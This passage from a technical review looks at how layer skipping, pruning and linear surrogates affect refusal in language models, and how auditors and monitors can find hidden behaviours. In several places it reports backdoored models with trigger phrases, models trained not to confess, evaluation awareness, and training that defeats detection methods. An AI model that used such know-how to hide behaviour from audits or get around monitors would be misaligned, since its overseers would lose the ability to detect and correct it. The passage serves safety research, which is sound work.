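Copying weights between models gives more direct evidence. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) took two pairs of models with the same architecture. One model in each pair had received safety training that the other lacked. They copied some of the safety-trained model's weights into its partner and counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused. They tested only requests that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered.

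The table shows their largest test, on a pair of 28-layer models from the Qwen family. It used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Weights copied | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| MLPs, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| MLPs, layers 8 to 11 only | 13 | 1 |
| First half of the network | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the network | 44 | 7 |

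The MLP weights clearly account for much more of the refusal behaviour than the attention weights do, and also for most of the unwanted refusals. But the two parts work together, since copying all the MLPs produced 61 refusals and copying all the attention parts produced 8, for a total of 69, well short of 100.

The evidence for particular layers is weaker. Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs into groups of four layers and searched for the best combination, adding one group at a time. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, which covered two model pairs and three smaller sets of requests. However, in one search no group produced any refusals on its own, and in another, five of the seven groups tied. A secondary count of acceptable answers that were not explicit refusals broke ties.

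In the larger test, layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals and the next-best group, layers 20 to 23, produced 11. The count peaked at 64 with six of the seven groups and fell to 61 with all seven. Refusal in this model therefore depends on weights throughout the MLPs, with a modest concentration in one region.

The two model pairs also differed in which half of the network transferred more refusals. In the Qwen pair, it was the second half. In the other pair, built on Llama 3.1 8B, copying the first half produced 18 refusals on one set of 30 requests, and copying the second half produced none. Zong and colleagues note that their method shows where a model stores safety-relevant information but doesn't show how it computes a refusal.

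Refusal looks more localised at the level of individual weights. According to Zong and colleagues, a 2024 study by Wei and colleagues found that safety-critical regions made up about 3% of the parameters. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, found "safety neurons" that made up less than 1% of the model. Such small sets can be spread over many layers, and most of what each layer does may be unrelated to safety. A score for a whole layer would then hardly reflect the parts that matter for safety.

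Where refusal sits in a model also depends partly on how developers trained it. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually removed safety-critical neurons during fine-tuning while training the rest of the model to restore safe behaviour. Across four models from three vendors, the retrained versions were considerably harder to make unsafe by pruning (removing selected weights). A map of where refusal sits in one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next.

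### Skipping layers in Llama 3 8B

Li and Harris ran the most informative experiments on whether safety depends on dispensable layers. They studied FlexiDepth, a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct in which a router selects which of layers 17 to 32 to run for each token. They compared it with DiffSkip, which skips only MLPs, and with two methods that permanently reduce the model from 32 layers to 24: ShortGPT, which deletes the layers with the lowest Block Influence, and LaCo, which merges layers. They also built their own layer-skipping model, SafeDepth.

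| Model | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | Harmful responses, StrongREJECT | Harmless requests refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Llama 3 8B | 67.0% | 70.4% | 8.33% | 0.32% | 4.4% |
| FlexiDepth | 65.5% | 65.7% | 41.67% | 1.60% | 12.0% |
| DiffSkip | 63.4% | 63.3% | 31.25% | 2.24% | 12.0% |
| ShortGPT | 30.3% | 2.1% | 60.42% | 73.16% | 76.8% |
| LaCo | 33.9% | 2.6% | 41.67% | 25.88% | 46.4% |
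| SafeDepth | 58.8% | 66.6% | 30.21% | 0.92% | 4.0% |

FlexiDepth lost less than two points on MMLU and less than five on GSM8K, but its harmful responses on WildJailbreak rose fivefold. Its score on one programming test also fell, from 55.3% to 44.7%, but safety declined far more than most other abilities.

The increase came mostly from disguised requests. On StrongREJECT, which contains mostly plain harmful requests, FlexiDepth gave a harmful response only 1.6% of the time. On a set of human-written jailbreaks, the rate rose from 9.0% to 55.4%. FlexiDepth also refused more harmless requests than the full model on XSTest, so skipping layers made it worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not just more willing to comply.

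Li and Harris then made FlexiDepth run all the layers it would otherwise have skipped. Running them only while the model read the prompt lowered the harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak from 41.67% to 9.6%, compared with 36.4% when they ran only while it wrote the answer. But running them only during prompt processing also led FlexiDepth to refuse 27.6% of the harmless XSTest requests. When every layer ran in both phases, it refused 7.2% of those requests and its harmful-response rate was 7.6%.

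They also restored one layer at a time, keeping the rest of FlexiDepth's choices unless stated otherwise:

| Layer restored | Phase | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 50.0% |
| 18 | prompt processing | 21.9% |
| 18 | writing the answer | 50.0% |
| 20 | prompt processing | 21.9% |
| 23 | prompt processing | 46.9% |
| 32 | prompt processing | 50.0% |

Restoring certain other layers made the model more harmful. The number of layers a model runs doesn't determine its safety, because one extra layer can make it much safer, make no difference or make it more harmful.

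The size of the effect is uncertain. The starting rate of 50.0% differs from the earlier 41.67%, so this test probably used a different set of prompts. The percentages are consistent with 16, 7 and 15 harmful responses out of 32, which would be a small sample. Layers 18 and 20 also stand out among 16 candidates, and the largest of many noisy estimates tends to overstate the true effect.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. Layers 18 and 20 are in the second half of the network, where Zhao and colleagues (2024) deleted layers and found that they contributed almost nothing to refusal. FlexiDepth's router skipped computation there with little effect on most ordinary tasks, yet restoring some of it prevented many harmful answers.

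SafeDepth provides a cleaner comparison because Li and Harris trained it in two stages. The first stage aimed to save computation while preserving ordinary answers. After it, the model solved 67.8% of the GSM8K problems and gave harmful responses to 46.8% of the WildJailbreak requests. The second stage used safety feedback to change which layers the router skipped, and left all other weights unchanged. GSM8K accuracy fell by about one point, and the harmful response rate fell to 30.2%. Two ways of skipping layers can therefore be almost equally good at mathematics but differ greatly in safety. The second stage could also teach the router to skip layers it had previously run, because some layers contributed to harmful answers.

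None of these experiments tests a fixed linear surrogate. When SafeDepth skips a block, a small trained network called an adapter computes

new h = h + W₂ · σ(W₁ · Norm(h))

where h is the stream, W₁ compresses it to fewer dimensions, σ is a nonlinear activation function and W₂ expands the result again. SafeDepth also continues to compute the vectors that later tokens need for attention. Removing the adapters reduced GSM8K accuracy from 66.6% to 4.0%, so skipping a layer in SafeDepth is very different from deleting it. A single matrix used for every token might preserve refusal better or worse than these adapters do.

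### Recognising harm and producing a refusal

A model needs an internal signal that a request is harmful, and it must turn that signal into a refusal. Li and Harris found that these two steps depend on different layers.

At each layer, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that uses the last prompt token's vector to predict whether a request is harmful. At layer 16, the probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one about 95% of the time. FlexiDepth can skip only later layers, so skipping hadn't removed this information. Yet of 200 harmful requests, 62 received a harmful answer even though the probe classified them as dangerous at layer 20.

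One experiment tested whether later layers affect the outcome by changing a single decision to run or skip a layer while keeping the prompt fixed. In six combinations of prompt and layer, skipping one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer. In another, running a skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal. But 170 other refusals remained refusals. A single later layer can therefore decide the outcome, but most of these refusals did not depend on the layer tested. FlexiDepth may do more damage because it can skip many layers while processing the same prompt.

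A probe shows only that a classifier can read the information, not that the model uses it. In another experiment, Li and Harris took the last token's vector at layer 16 from a request about attacking software and put it into a request about repairing the same kind of weakness. The model began with a sentence that sounded like a refusal, then explained the repair anyway. A random vector of the same length had no such effect. This suggests that the state at layer 16 influences refusal, though it is a single example.

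Studies may disagree about safety layers partly because they test different things. Comparing the vectors of malicious and normal requests shows where their difference appears, while changing a late layer tests whether that difference affects the model's output. The studies also used different models, which may contribute to the disagreement.

### Deleting the layers with the lowest scores

ShortGPT is the closest to a direct test of compressibility scores because it relies on Block Influence. In Li and Harris's comparison, compression with ShortGPT led to harmful responses to 60.42% of the WildJailbreak requests, compared with 41.67% for LaCo. Low Block Influence did not guarantee that the eight layers could be removed without harming safety.

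But the hypothesis concerns layers that can be removed without loss, and removing these eight caused large losses. Both shortened models solved fewer than 3% of the GSM8K problems. On WildJailbreak, 98% of ShortGPT's answers and 89% of LaCo's got stuck in repetition. ShortGPT also refused more than three quarters of the harmless XSTest requests, yet gave harmful responses to nearly three quarters of the StrongREJECT requests. It had evidently lost much of its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, along with most of its other abilities. An automatic classifier judged the responses, and it may be unreliable on repetitive text.

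DiffSkip's figures need similar caution, because 92% of its WildJailbreak answers were repetitive even though it scored well on benchmarks. Only 4% of FlexiDepth's were repetitive, so it is better evidence that a model can lose safety without a general breakdown.

### Compressing components that seem critical to safety

If safety behaviour sat in the parts of a model that are hard to compress, compressing those parts should damage refusal more than compressing others. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this in LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that accepts both images and text.

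They first looked for components that affect refusal. They paired harmful inputs with similar harmless ones, swapped the activity of one component at a time between them, and measured the change in the model's preference for refusal words. The largest effect came from the projector, which converts the image encoder's output into vectors for the language model. Attention components in layers 13 to 16 and MLPs in layers 17 and 19 had the next largest effects.

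They then set half the weights to zero in the 30 components with the largest effects, and compared the result with that of doing the same to other components. A second model judged whether each response to a harmful input was a coherent refusal, an incoherent failure or a harmful answer.

| Components pruned | Coherent refusals | Incoherent responses | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
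| 30 "safety-critical" components | 32.5% | 2.1% | 65.4% |
| 30 random components, average of ten trials | 32.6% | 2.2% | 65.2% |
| The 51 other components | 27.7% | 12.6% | 59.7% |
| Projector only | 35.8% | 1.0% | 63.2% |

Pruning the supposedly critical components impaired refusal no more than pruning random ones. This counts against the claim that the parts most important to safety are unusually hard to compress.

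This result is weaker evidence against localisation itself. The components lost half their weights but remained in place. The pruning method, Wanda, keeps the weights with the largest product of weight size and typical input size, so the pruned components may still have functioned mostly as before. The random sets must also have included some critical components. If Elluru and colleagues drew them from all 81 components, each set would have contained about 11 of the critical 30 on average. The model was also a weak test case because it refused only 39% of the harmful inputs before pruning.

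Elluru and colleagues describe safety in these models as "neither fully localized nor fully diffuse". Their measurements at different layers suggest that it builds up gradually. When they translated the residual stream into word predictions, the probability of refusal words on harmful inputs was 0.05% at layer 12, 1.4% at layer 16 and 19.6% by layer 37, while on harmless inputs it stayed below 2.5%. Many layers could contribute to this rise, so it might persist even if a few of them became less accurate.

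In vision-language models, too, damage to one component can make another behave unsafely. Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues found that skipping the later layers of the image encoder made three such models more likely to give harmful responses. Yet the original LLaVA design, as Elluru and colleagues describe it, keeps a pretrained image encoder frozen, so the encoder learns nothing about refusal during the model's training. The harmful responses may occur because the language model receives image vectors unlike those in its training and fails to recognise harmful content in them. Deleting a layer from a text model likewise doesn't establish that the layer produces refusals, because it may only have supplied inputs that refusal depends on.

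### Why pruning can lower refusal or raise it

Pruning for efficiency usually weakens refusal. When Elluru and colleagues pruned LLaVA more widely with Wanda, coherent refusals fell from 39.0% of responses to 31.7% with 30% of weights removed, and to 22.0% with 50% removed. At 50%, another 22% of responses were incoherent, which made the model look slightly less harmful by reducing harmful answers from 61.0% to 56.1%. Among coherent responses, however, the share of refusals fell from 39% to 28%.

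Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, tried to prevent this loss by modifying a method that chooses what to prune afresh as new inputs arrive. Their version compares the model's internal activity with stored records from harmful and safe prompts. If the activity is closer to the harmful records, the method protects the channels (individual inputs to a weight matrix) that harmful prompts usually activate most. At 30% pruning, the model that benefited most refused 57% of the time with this protection and 38% without it. The published text and table give different figures for some other results, but the protected version does better in both.

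Pruning can also make a model refuse more. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for weights in Mistral 7B that were much more active when the model wrote unsafe answers than when it wrote safe ones. They removed about 3% of all parameters in small steps, checking the model as they went. On a set of harmful requests, refusals rose from 55.7% to 93.2%, and unsafe responses fell from 22.8% to 1.2%.

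The pruned model also refused 46.0% of harmless requests, up from 22.7% before pruning. Its average score for general conversation fell from 8.07 to 7.13. Removing the same share of parameters in a single uniform pass reduced unsafe responses only to 11.2% and lowered the conversation score to 2.70.

These results are compatible if an answer depends on competing tendencies to refuse and to comply. Suppose the model gives refusal a score of 2 and compliance a score of 1. If a softmax turns these scores into probabilities, the model refuses 73% of the time. Pruning that lowers the refusal score by 1.5 reduces the refusal rate to 38%, while pruning that lowers the compliance score by 1.5 raises it to 92%. Both cases remove weights that affect the answer, but whether refusals become more or less common depends on which tendency those weights supported.

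The two studies even pruned the same kinds of matrix. Patel and colleagues removed channels from the last matrix of the attention part and the last of the MLP. Si and colleagues considered more kinds, but their search always selected these two. So knowing which kind of matrix an engineer pruned is not enough to predict whether the model will refuse more or less.

Si and colleagues argue that pruning leaves the recognition of unsafe prompts intact, because the pruned and original models had almost the same loss on the words of those prompts. Loss measures how well a model predicts those words, which is not quite the same as recognising that they are harmful. The rise in refusals fits their explanation, but it also fits a general increase in caution. The pruned model refused more harmless requests too, which suggests that caution caused some of the rise.

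### What compressibility scores can detect

A score computed on ordinary text can easily miss computation that matters only for harmful requests. Suppose one in 1,000 calibration tokens comes from such a request, and on these tokens a layer adds a special update whose squared length equals the layer's average output variance. The update makes up about 0.1% of the total variance, so a linear surrogate that missed it completely would have a normalised error only about 0.001 higher. If the update's squared length were ten times as large, the error would rise by about 0.01, and an engineer could still call the layer nearly linear.

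Patel and colleagues' results show that an ordinary pruning score preserves refusal better than chance but misses channels that matter to it. Their baseline scores channels by the size of their weights and activity, without treating harmful prompts differently. From the relative improvements they report, it kept roughly 18% to 31% more refusals than random pruning across three models. Protecting the channels active on harmful prompts added a further 13% to 50%.

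That comparison concerns channels within layers, so it doesn't show whether Block Influence or a linear surrogate's error can identify whole layers that matter for safety. In their single-layer experiment, Li and Harris measured how restoring each layer from 17 to 32 affects harmful responses. To test this, a researcher could compute the usual compressibility scores for the same 16 layers of Llama 3 8B and check whether the layers with the largest effects, such as 18 and 20, rank as hard to compress.

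## What a linear surrogate can tell an auditor

An audit examines a model's internals for behaviour that ordinary tests may miss. A model might, for example, answer normally until a secret phrase appears in the prompt and then start writing malicious code. Auditors could use linear surrogates to choose which layers to examine, study a simple copy instead of the layer itself, or decide where in the network to place a monitor.

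### Choosing which layers to examine

Analysing a layer in detail takes a lot of work, so it would help to know which layers an auditor can skip. In the best case, a linear model with matrix W and bias b reproduces a layer's update on every input that matters. The auditor can then read the layer's whole effect from W and b, and spend the remaining time on layers that no linear model fits.

Poor linear fit can point an auditor to the layers that matter for a behaviour only if those layers are the ones that are hard to fit. Suppose a model misbehaves only when two cues appear together. One layer adds up the cues, which gives 0, 1 or 2, and a later layer gives a nonzero output only if the sum is above 1.5. The adding layer is linear, but the behaviour depends on it as much as on the later one. The later layer can look linear too. If the two cues never appear together in the calibration data,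 the sum never exceeds 1, so the later layer always outputs zero and a matrix of zeros fits it exactly.

The experiments with FlexiDepth and SafeDepth already cast doubt on this use, because skipping layers that ordinary tasks hardly needed made harmful answers much more common. No one seems to have published a direct test, which would plant a behaviour by training only certain blocks and then check whether compressibility scores identify those blocks. An auditor who examines eight of 32 blocks at random has a one-in-four chance of including any particular block, so the scores would have to do better than that.

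### Why average loss hides a rare behaviour

Suppose a behaviour appears at one token in 100,000, and a surrogate erases it. The loss at that token rises by 10 nats (units of loss measured with the natural logarithm), so the model gives the token about 22,000 times less probability. Averaged over all tokens, the loss rises by only 10/100,000 = 0.0001 nats, which raises perplexity by 0.01%. Of the MLP replacements in GPT-2 Large, the one that raised perplexity least still raised it by 0.38%, which is 38 times as much.

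Detecting such a small change would take a great deal of text. Suppose the difference in loss between the two models has a standard deviation of 0.3 from token to token. The average difference over N tokens then has a standard error of 0.3/√N, and it takes 36 million tokens to reduce that error to half the size of the effect. Even then, the auditor would see that the loss was slightly higher but would not know why.

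The data used to fit the surrogate can also miss the behaviour. Balogh fitted surrogates on 10,000 tokens, and a sample of that size has only about a 10% chance of containing the behaviour even once. A surrogate that erases the behaviour can therefore pass every test of fit and perplexity described so far. Tests on harmful requests would reveal the loss only if one of the requests triggered the behaviour, and an auditor who already had such a request would hardly need the surrogate to find the behaviour.

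### Simplified models outside their calibration data

An auditor may want to study a linear surrogate instead of the layer itself because a matrix is easy to analyse. The surrogate has to match the layer on the inputs the auditor is worried about, which are usually unlike the calibration data.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified models still match the original on new kinds of input. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the matching opening bracket, which the second layer's attention does by comparing vectors called keys and queries. The researchers reduced these vectors to as few as four dimensions. On bracket patterns from the training data, the simplified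 and original models made the same prediction nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the simplified model was often wrong, although the original still predicted almost perfectly.

A simplified model can also do better than the original. When Friedman and colleagues restricted the model's attention to the highest-scoring bracket, the simplified version was slightly more accurate than the original on sequences nested more deeply than any in training. An auditor who studied only that version would have overestimated the original's accuracy on those sequences.

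Four-layer models trained on Java code showed a similar gap. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on words that had already appeared in the same function, and to as little as 61% when the code was in another programming language. This head seems to copy earlier text. The gap was smaller for whitespace and keywords, which a model can often predict from nearby characters. Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap.

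Least squares can fail in a similar way. Suppose two coordinates of the residual stream are always equal in the calibration data, and a layer's output is the first of them. A fit with a small penalty on large coefficients gives each coordinate a weight of about 0.5 and makes almost no error on that data. If an unusual prompt sets the first coordinate to 1 and the second to 0, the layer outputs 1 but the surrogate outputs about 0.5.

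Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time in small models, rather than fitting matrices to whole layers. No one seems to have repeated their experiment in a large language model using fixed surrogates. The closest evidence comes from Erdogan and colleagues, whose surrogates did more harm than deletion when the test text came from a different source than the calibration text.

Agreement on the most likely words is a particularly weak test. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that a small part of a model's computation, mostly in early layers, can reconstruct the top of the output distribution. A simplified model can therefore agree with the original about the most likely next words while leaving out most of what the original computes.

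### Keeping the error as an explicit term

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a way to study a substitute while keeping track of what it misses. They replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model and of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder, a trained network that rebuilds the MLPs' outputs from millions of "features", at most a few hundred of which are active at any token. The transcoder isn't a linear surrogate, because each feature switches on only above a threshold, but an auditor faces the same question of how far to trust it.

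The transcoder's normalised error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. When the transcoder replaced the smaller model's MLPs, the resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard: the original model answered them correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues record the error at every layer and token and add it back. If y is an MLP's true output on the prompt and ŷ the transcoder's, they write

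y = ŷ + e

and treat e as a constant. They also freeze the attention weights and the numbers that normalisation divides by. The substitute then reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly.

An auditor could do the same with a linear surrogate by writing y = Wx + b + e, where e is the error. The exact match is no evidence that the surrogate is good, because adding the error back makes any surrogate match. Even a matrix of zeros matches, with e equal to the whole update. It is more useful to measure how much of the model's answer depends on the error terms, which Ameisen and colleagues do by tracing influence backwards from the output. In one example, 61% of the influence traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest started in error terms, which have no explanation. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the share traced to the prompt fell to 37%.

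Error terms can account for most of the activity on the prompts an auditor cares about. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. They found features related to refusal where the answer begins, but almost everything active on the scrambled words was error, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. They consider this unsurprising because the prompt was very unlike typical text.

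A large error shows that the surrogate doesn't cover a prompt, not that the prompt is dangerous. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and the error is unusually large on 90% of dangerous prompts and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 prompts, an auditor who flags large errors would flag 90 dangerous prompts and 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged prompts would be dangerous. A small error doesn't show that a prompt is safe either, because the linear part may carry the dangerous behaviour, and later layers can enlarge a small error, as in Hinostroza and colleagues' construction.

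Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a substitute with no error on its training data might work differently from the original. They tested for this by changing the state of both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the changes in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Freezing attention also leaves gaps in the trace. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the trace showed that it picked option B because B was marked as correct, but not how it recognised the right year.

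In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that an explanation drawn from a substitute is first of all an explanation of the substitute. Matching outputs can't distinguish two mechanisms that behave alike in the tests. They consider it better evidence to intervene on the original model and check whether the predicted effect occurs. In one experiment they discuss, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The features came from the substitute, a transcoder, so the test still partly depends on it.

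### Surrogates for all the later layers

The surrogates that auditors have used replace every layer after a chosen one, rather than a single layer, which lets the auditor translate an intermediate vector into words. Researchers call these tools lenses, and the main ones differ in the same way as deletion, fixed surrogates and prompt-specific surrogates do. The logit lens applies the model's final word-scoring step directly to the intermediate vector, which amounts to deleting the later layers. The tuned lens replaces those layers with a matrix and a constant, trained to match the model's final predictions.

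The newest is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they computed the Jacobian from that layer to the final vectors at the same and later tokens, and averaged it over 1,000 prompts. If J is the average, h the intermediate vector and U the matrix that turns final vectors into word scores, the lens computes

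word scores = U · Norm(J · h)

A single fixed matrix can combine many prompt-specific surrogates. *Silent Alarm* (2026) explains that the matrix's scores show what the model could go on to say, rather than predicting the next word.

By Stein's lemma, the average Jacobian and the least-squares matrix are the same if the inputs are normally distributed and alone determine the output. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) cites work that uses this result to analyse the lens as an approximate least-squares map. For the function x³ and normally distributed inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the least-squares slope are both 3. If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average slope is 1 and the least-squares slope is 0.6. Real streams don't meet the lemma's conditions, so the two matrices can differ.

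Although the tuned lens is the better predictor, it may be less useful for an audit. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, report Gurnee and colleagues' argument that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer when a question has an unstated intermediate step, which an auditor usually wants to see.

Averaging also hides rare behaviour. If the slope from a layer to the output is 1 on ordinary tokens and 100 at one token in 100,000, the average slope is 1.001. The lens can still be useful if the auditor applies it to a vector from the rare case, because the vector may contain the relevant concept even when the matrix reflects only ordinary text.

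### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers test auditing tools by training models to have a hidden behaviour and checking whether an auditor can find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models covering 14 behaviours, including flattery and secret political loyalties, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model with different tools and made at most ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

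The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which generates many varied text openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or change the model's internals did less well. On one group of models that was relatively easy to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The logit lens, the only one of these tools that replaces layers, helped little on any type of model. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced accurate clues that the agent failed to use.

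*How to train your model organism* (2026) also used the logit lens, and scored it by the probability it gave to words related to the planted behaviour. No auditing exercise seems to have used a matrix fitted to a single layer, or chosen which layers to examine by their compressibility.

The Jacobian lens has produced more encouraging results. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a model trained to exploit biases in its own reward system, and found words such as "reward" and "bias". In a model trained to write malicious code, they found "secretly" and "trick". They also found words such as "fake" and "fictional" when a model was taking a safety test, and removing these concepts from the stream could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not shown. But Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the analyses of the two misbehaving models used prompts that bring out the behaviour, and an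 auditor may not have such prompts.

Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore looked for hidden behaviours without knowing what triggers them. They planted several in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, including a fixed reply, a topic that the model works into its answers, and compliance with harmful requests. Their best method subtracts the original model's weights from the altered model's and finds the directions in which the difference is strongest. It then translates those directions into words with a refined Jacobian lens from the original model. In 11 of 12 settings, the first ten words included one that named the hidden behaviour.

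The lens was built from only 64 passages of Wikipedia text, none of which was meant to set off the behaviour. It could still help because the evidence came from the weights, and the lens was used only to translate that evidence into words. Taking evidence from the weights avoids the problem in the rare-behaviour calculation, but it requires access to the model from before the behaviour was added. The score is useful for comparing methods, but calculating it requires knowing the right word in advance, so it doesn't show that an auditor would recognise that word in a list.

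Methods that compare the two models' activations or output probabilities on ordinary text were easy to defeat. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the altered model to behave like the original whenever the trigger was absent, and the words that reveal the behaviour then ranked much lower in the methods' lists. The weight-based method was mostly unaffected by this training, but it missed the behaviour after other changes, such as reordering the MLP's hidden units, so no single method withstood both kinds of evasion.

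Control models were trained on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections were ruled out because these controls gave similar results. One method ranked the trigger phrase near the top of its list, but it also did so for the harmless control. The ranking showed that the model had learned to read the phrase, which is not evidence of a hidden behaviour.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can depend heavily on how researchers planted a behaviour, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with those that arise in ordinary training.

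### Gain curves and the placement of monitors

A monitor reads a model's internal state while it runs and raises an alarm if it detects something such as a harmful intention. Nettasinghe and Joseph mention that a model of how perturbations spread could help with monitoring, but they tested only steering. In the best case, a gain curve would show engineers where a concept still affects the output, so that they don't place a monitor where the model no longer uses the signal.

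A depth that works well for steering isn't necessarily good for monitoring. The gain measures how strongly a perturbation at a given depth affects the end of the network, whereas a monitor needs a signal that stands out from ordinary variation at its own depth. The table uses the earlier example, in which three blocks multiply a perturbation by 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5, with a signal of size 1 entering before block 1. Its values for ordinary variation are invented for illustration.

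| Position | Gain | Size of signal | Ordinary variation (standard deviation) | Signal in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before block 1 | 1.62 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Before block 2 | 1.35 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Before block 3 | 1.5 | 1.08 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The monitor works best before block 2, where the gain is lowest. A surrogate can predict both the gain and the size of the signal, but not how much the stream varies between prompts. Engineers can measure the signal and the variation directly by training a probe at every layer, which takes little compute for a network with a few dozen layers. This requires labelled examples, but so does computing the gain curve, because Nettasinghe and Joseph compute the concept direction from labelled text.

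Trying every layer and keeping the best one makes the monitor look better than it is. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which tested whether the Jacobian lens can predict a model's behaviour, avoided this by choosing the layers without looking at the labels. It took them from the range Gurnee and colleagues had identified, 38% to 92% of the way through the network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), that range comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may not suit other models.

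### What a sound report would contain

An audit report that uses a surrogate as evidence should first state whether the layer was deleted, replaced with a fixed surrogate, or approximated near one prompt, and whether the error was measured on the layer's update or on the whole residual stream. The main experiments with fixed surrogates measured perplexity and benchmark accuracy, but none seems to have measured refusal.

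An audit should report the surrogate's error on safety-relevant prompts separately from its error on average text. These prompts should include plain harmful requests, disguised ones, and harmless ones that look suspicious. FlexiDepth rarely gave harmful answers to plain requests but often did to jailbreaks, so an auditor can't assume that results on one kind of prompt hold for the others.

The report should also show the worst cases, including the prompts themselves, because an average or a short list of successes doesn't show them. If a surrogate preserves the refusal on all 200 test prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, by the usual 95% confidence limit of 3/n. That limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, and an attacker will look for different ones.

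Auditors who plan to simplify several layers have to test them together. In Salfati's experiment on Mistral, replacing one block did little damage, but replacing five ruined the model's predictions.

An auditor needs to compare results for the chosen layers with results for randomly chosen ones. In Elluru and colleagues' experiment, pruning the components that seemed critical to safety reduced refusals, but pruning random components reduced them just as much. With 19 random sets, a chosen set that is no different from the others has a one-in-20 chance of ranking first. An auditor comparing a model with an earlier version also needs a control model like those Petrowitsch and colleagues used.

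The auditor should also test at least some of the surrogate's predictions by changing the original model's state. A mathematical guarantee doesn't replace this test, because the quantities Dhor and Chen could estimate reliably were not the ones that best located a behaviour.

### Auditing a compressed model does not audit the original

Compression can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than the original. Si and colleagues' pruned version of Mistral gave far fewer unsafe responses than the original, so an auditor who tested only the pruned version would have missed most of the original's unsafe behavior. FlexiDepth was much less safe than the full Llama model, so an audit of only the full model would not have revealed FlexiDepth's lower safety.

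The same applies to what a model recognises internally. *Silent Alarm* proposes a procedure for comparing this across versions of a model that store their weights at different levels of precision, another common form of compression. The procedure applies the Jacobian lens to the last token before the answer and compares the 100 highest-scoring words at each layer. No one seems to have made such a comparison for layer replacement. Until someone does, an auditor has to examine the version that people will use.
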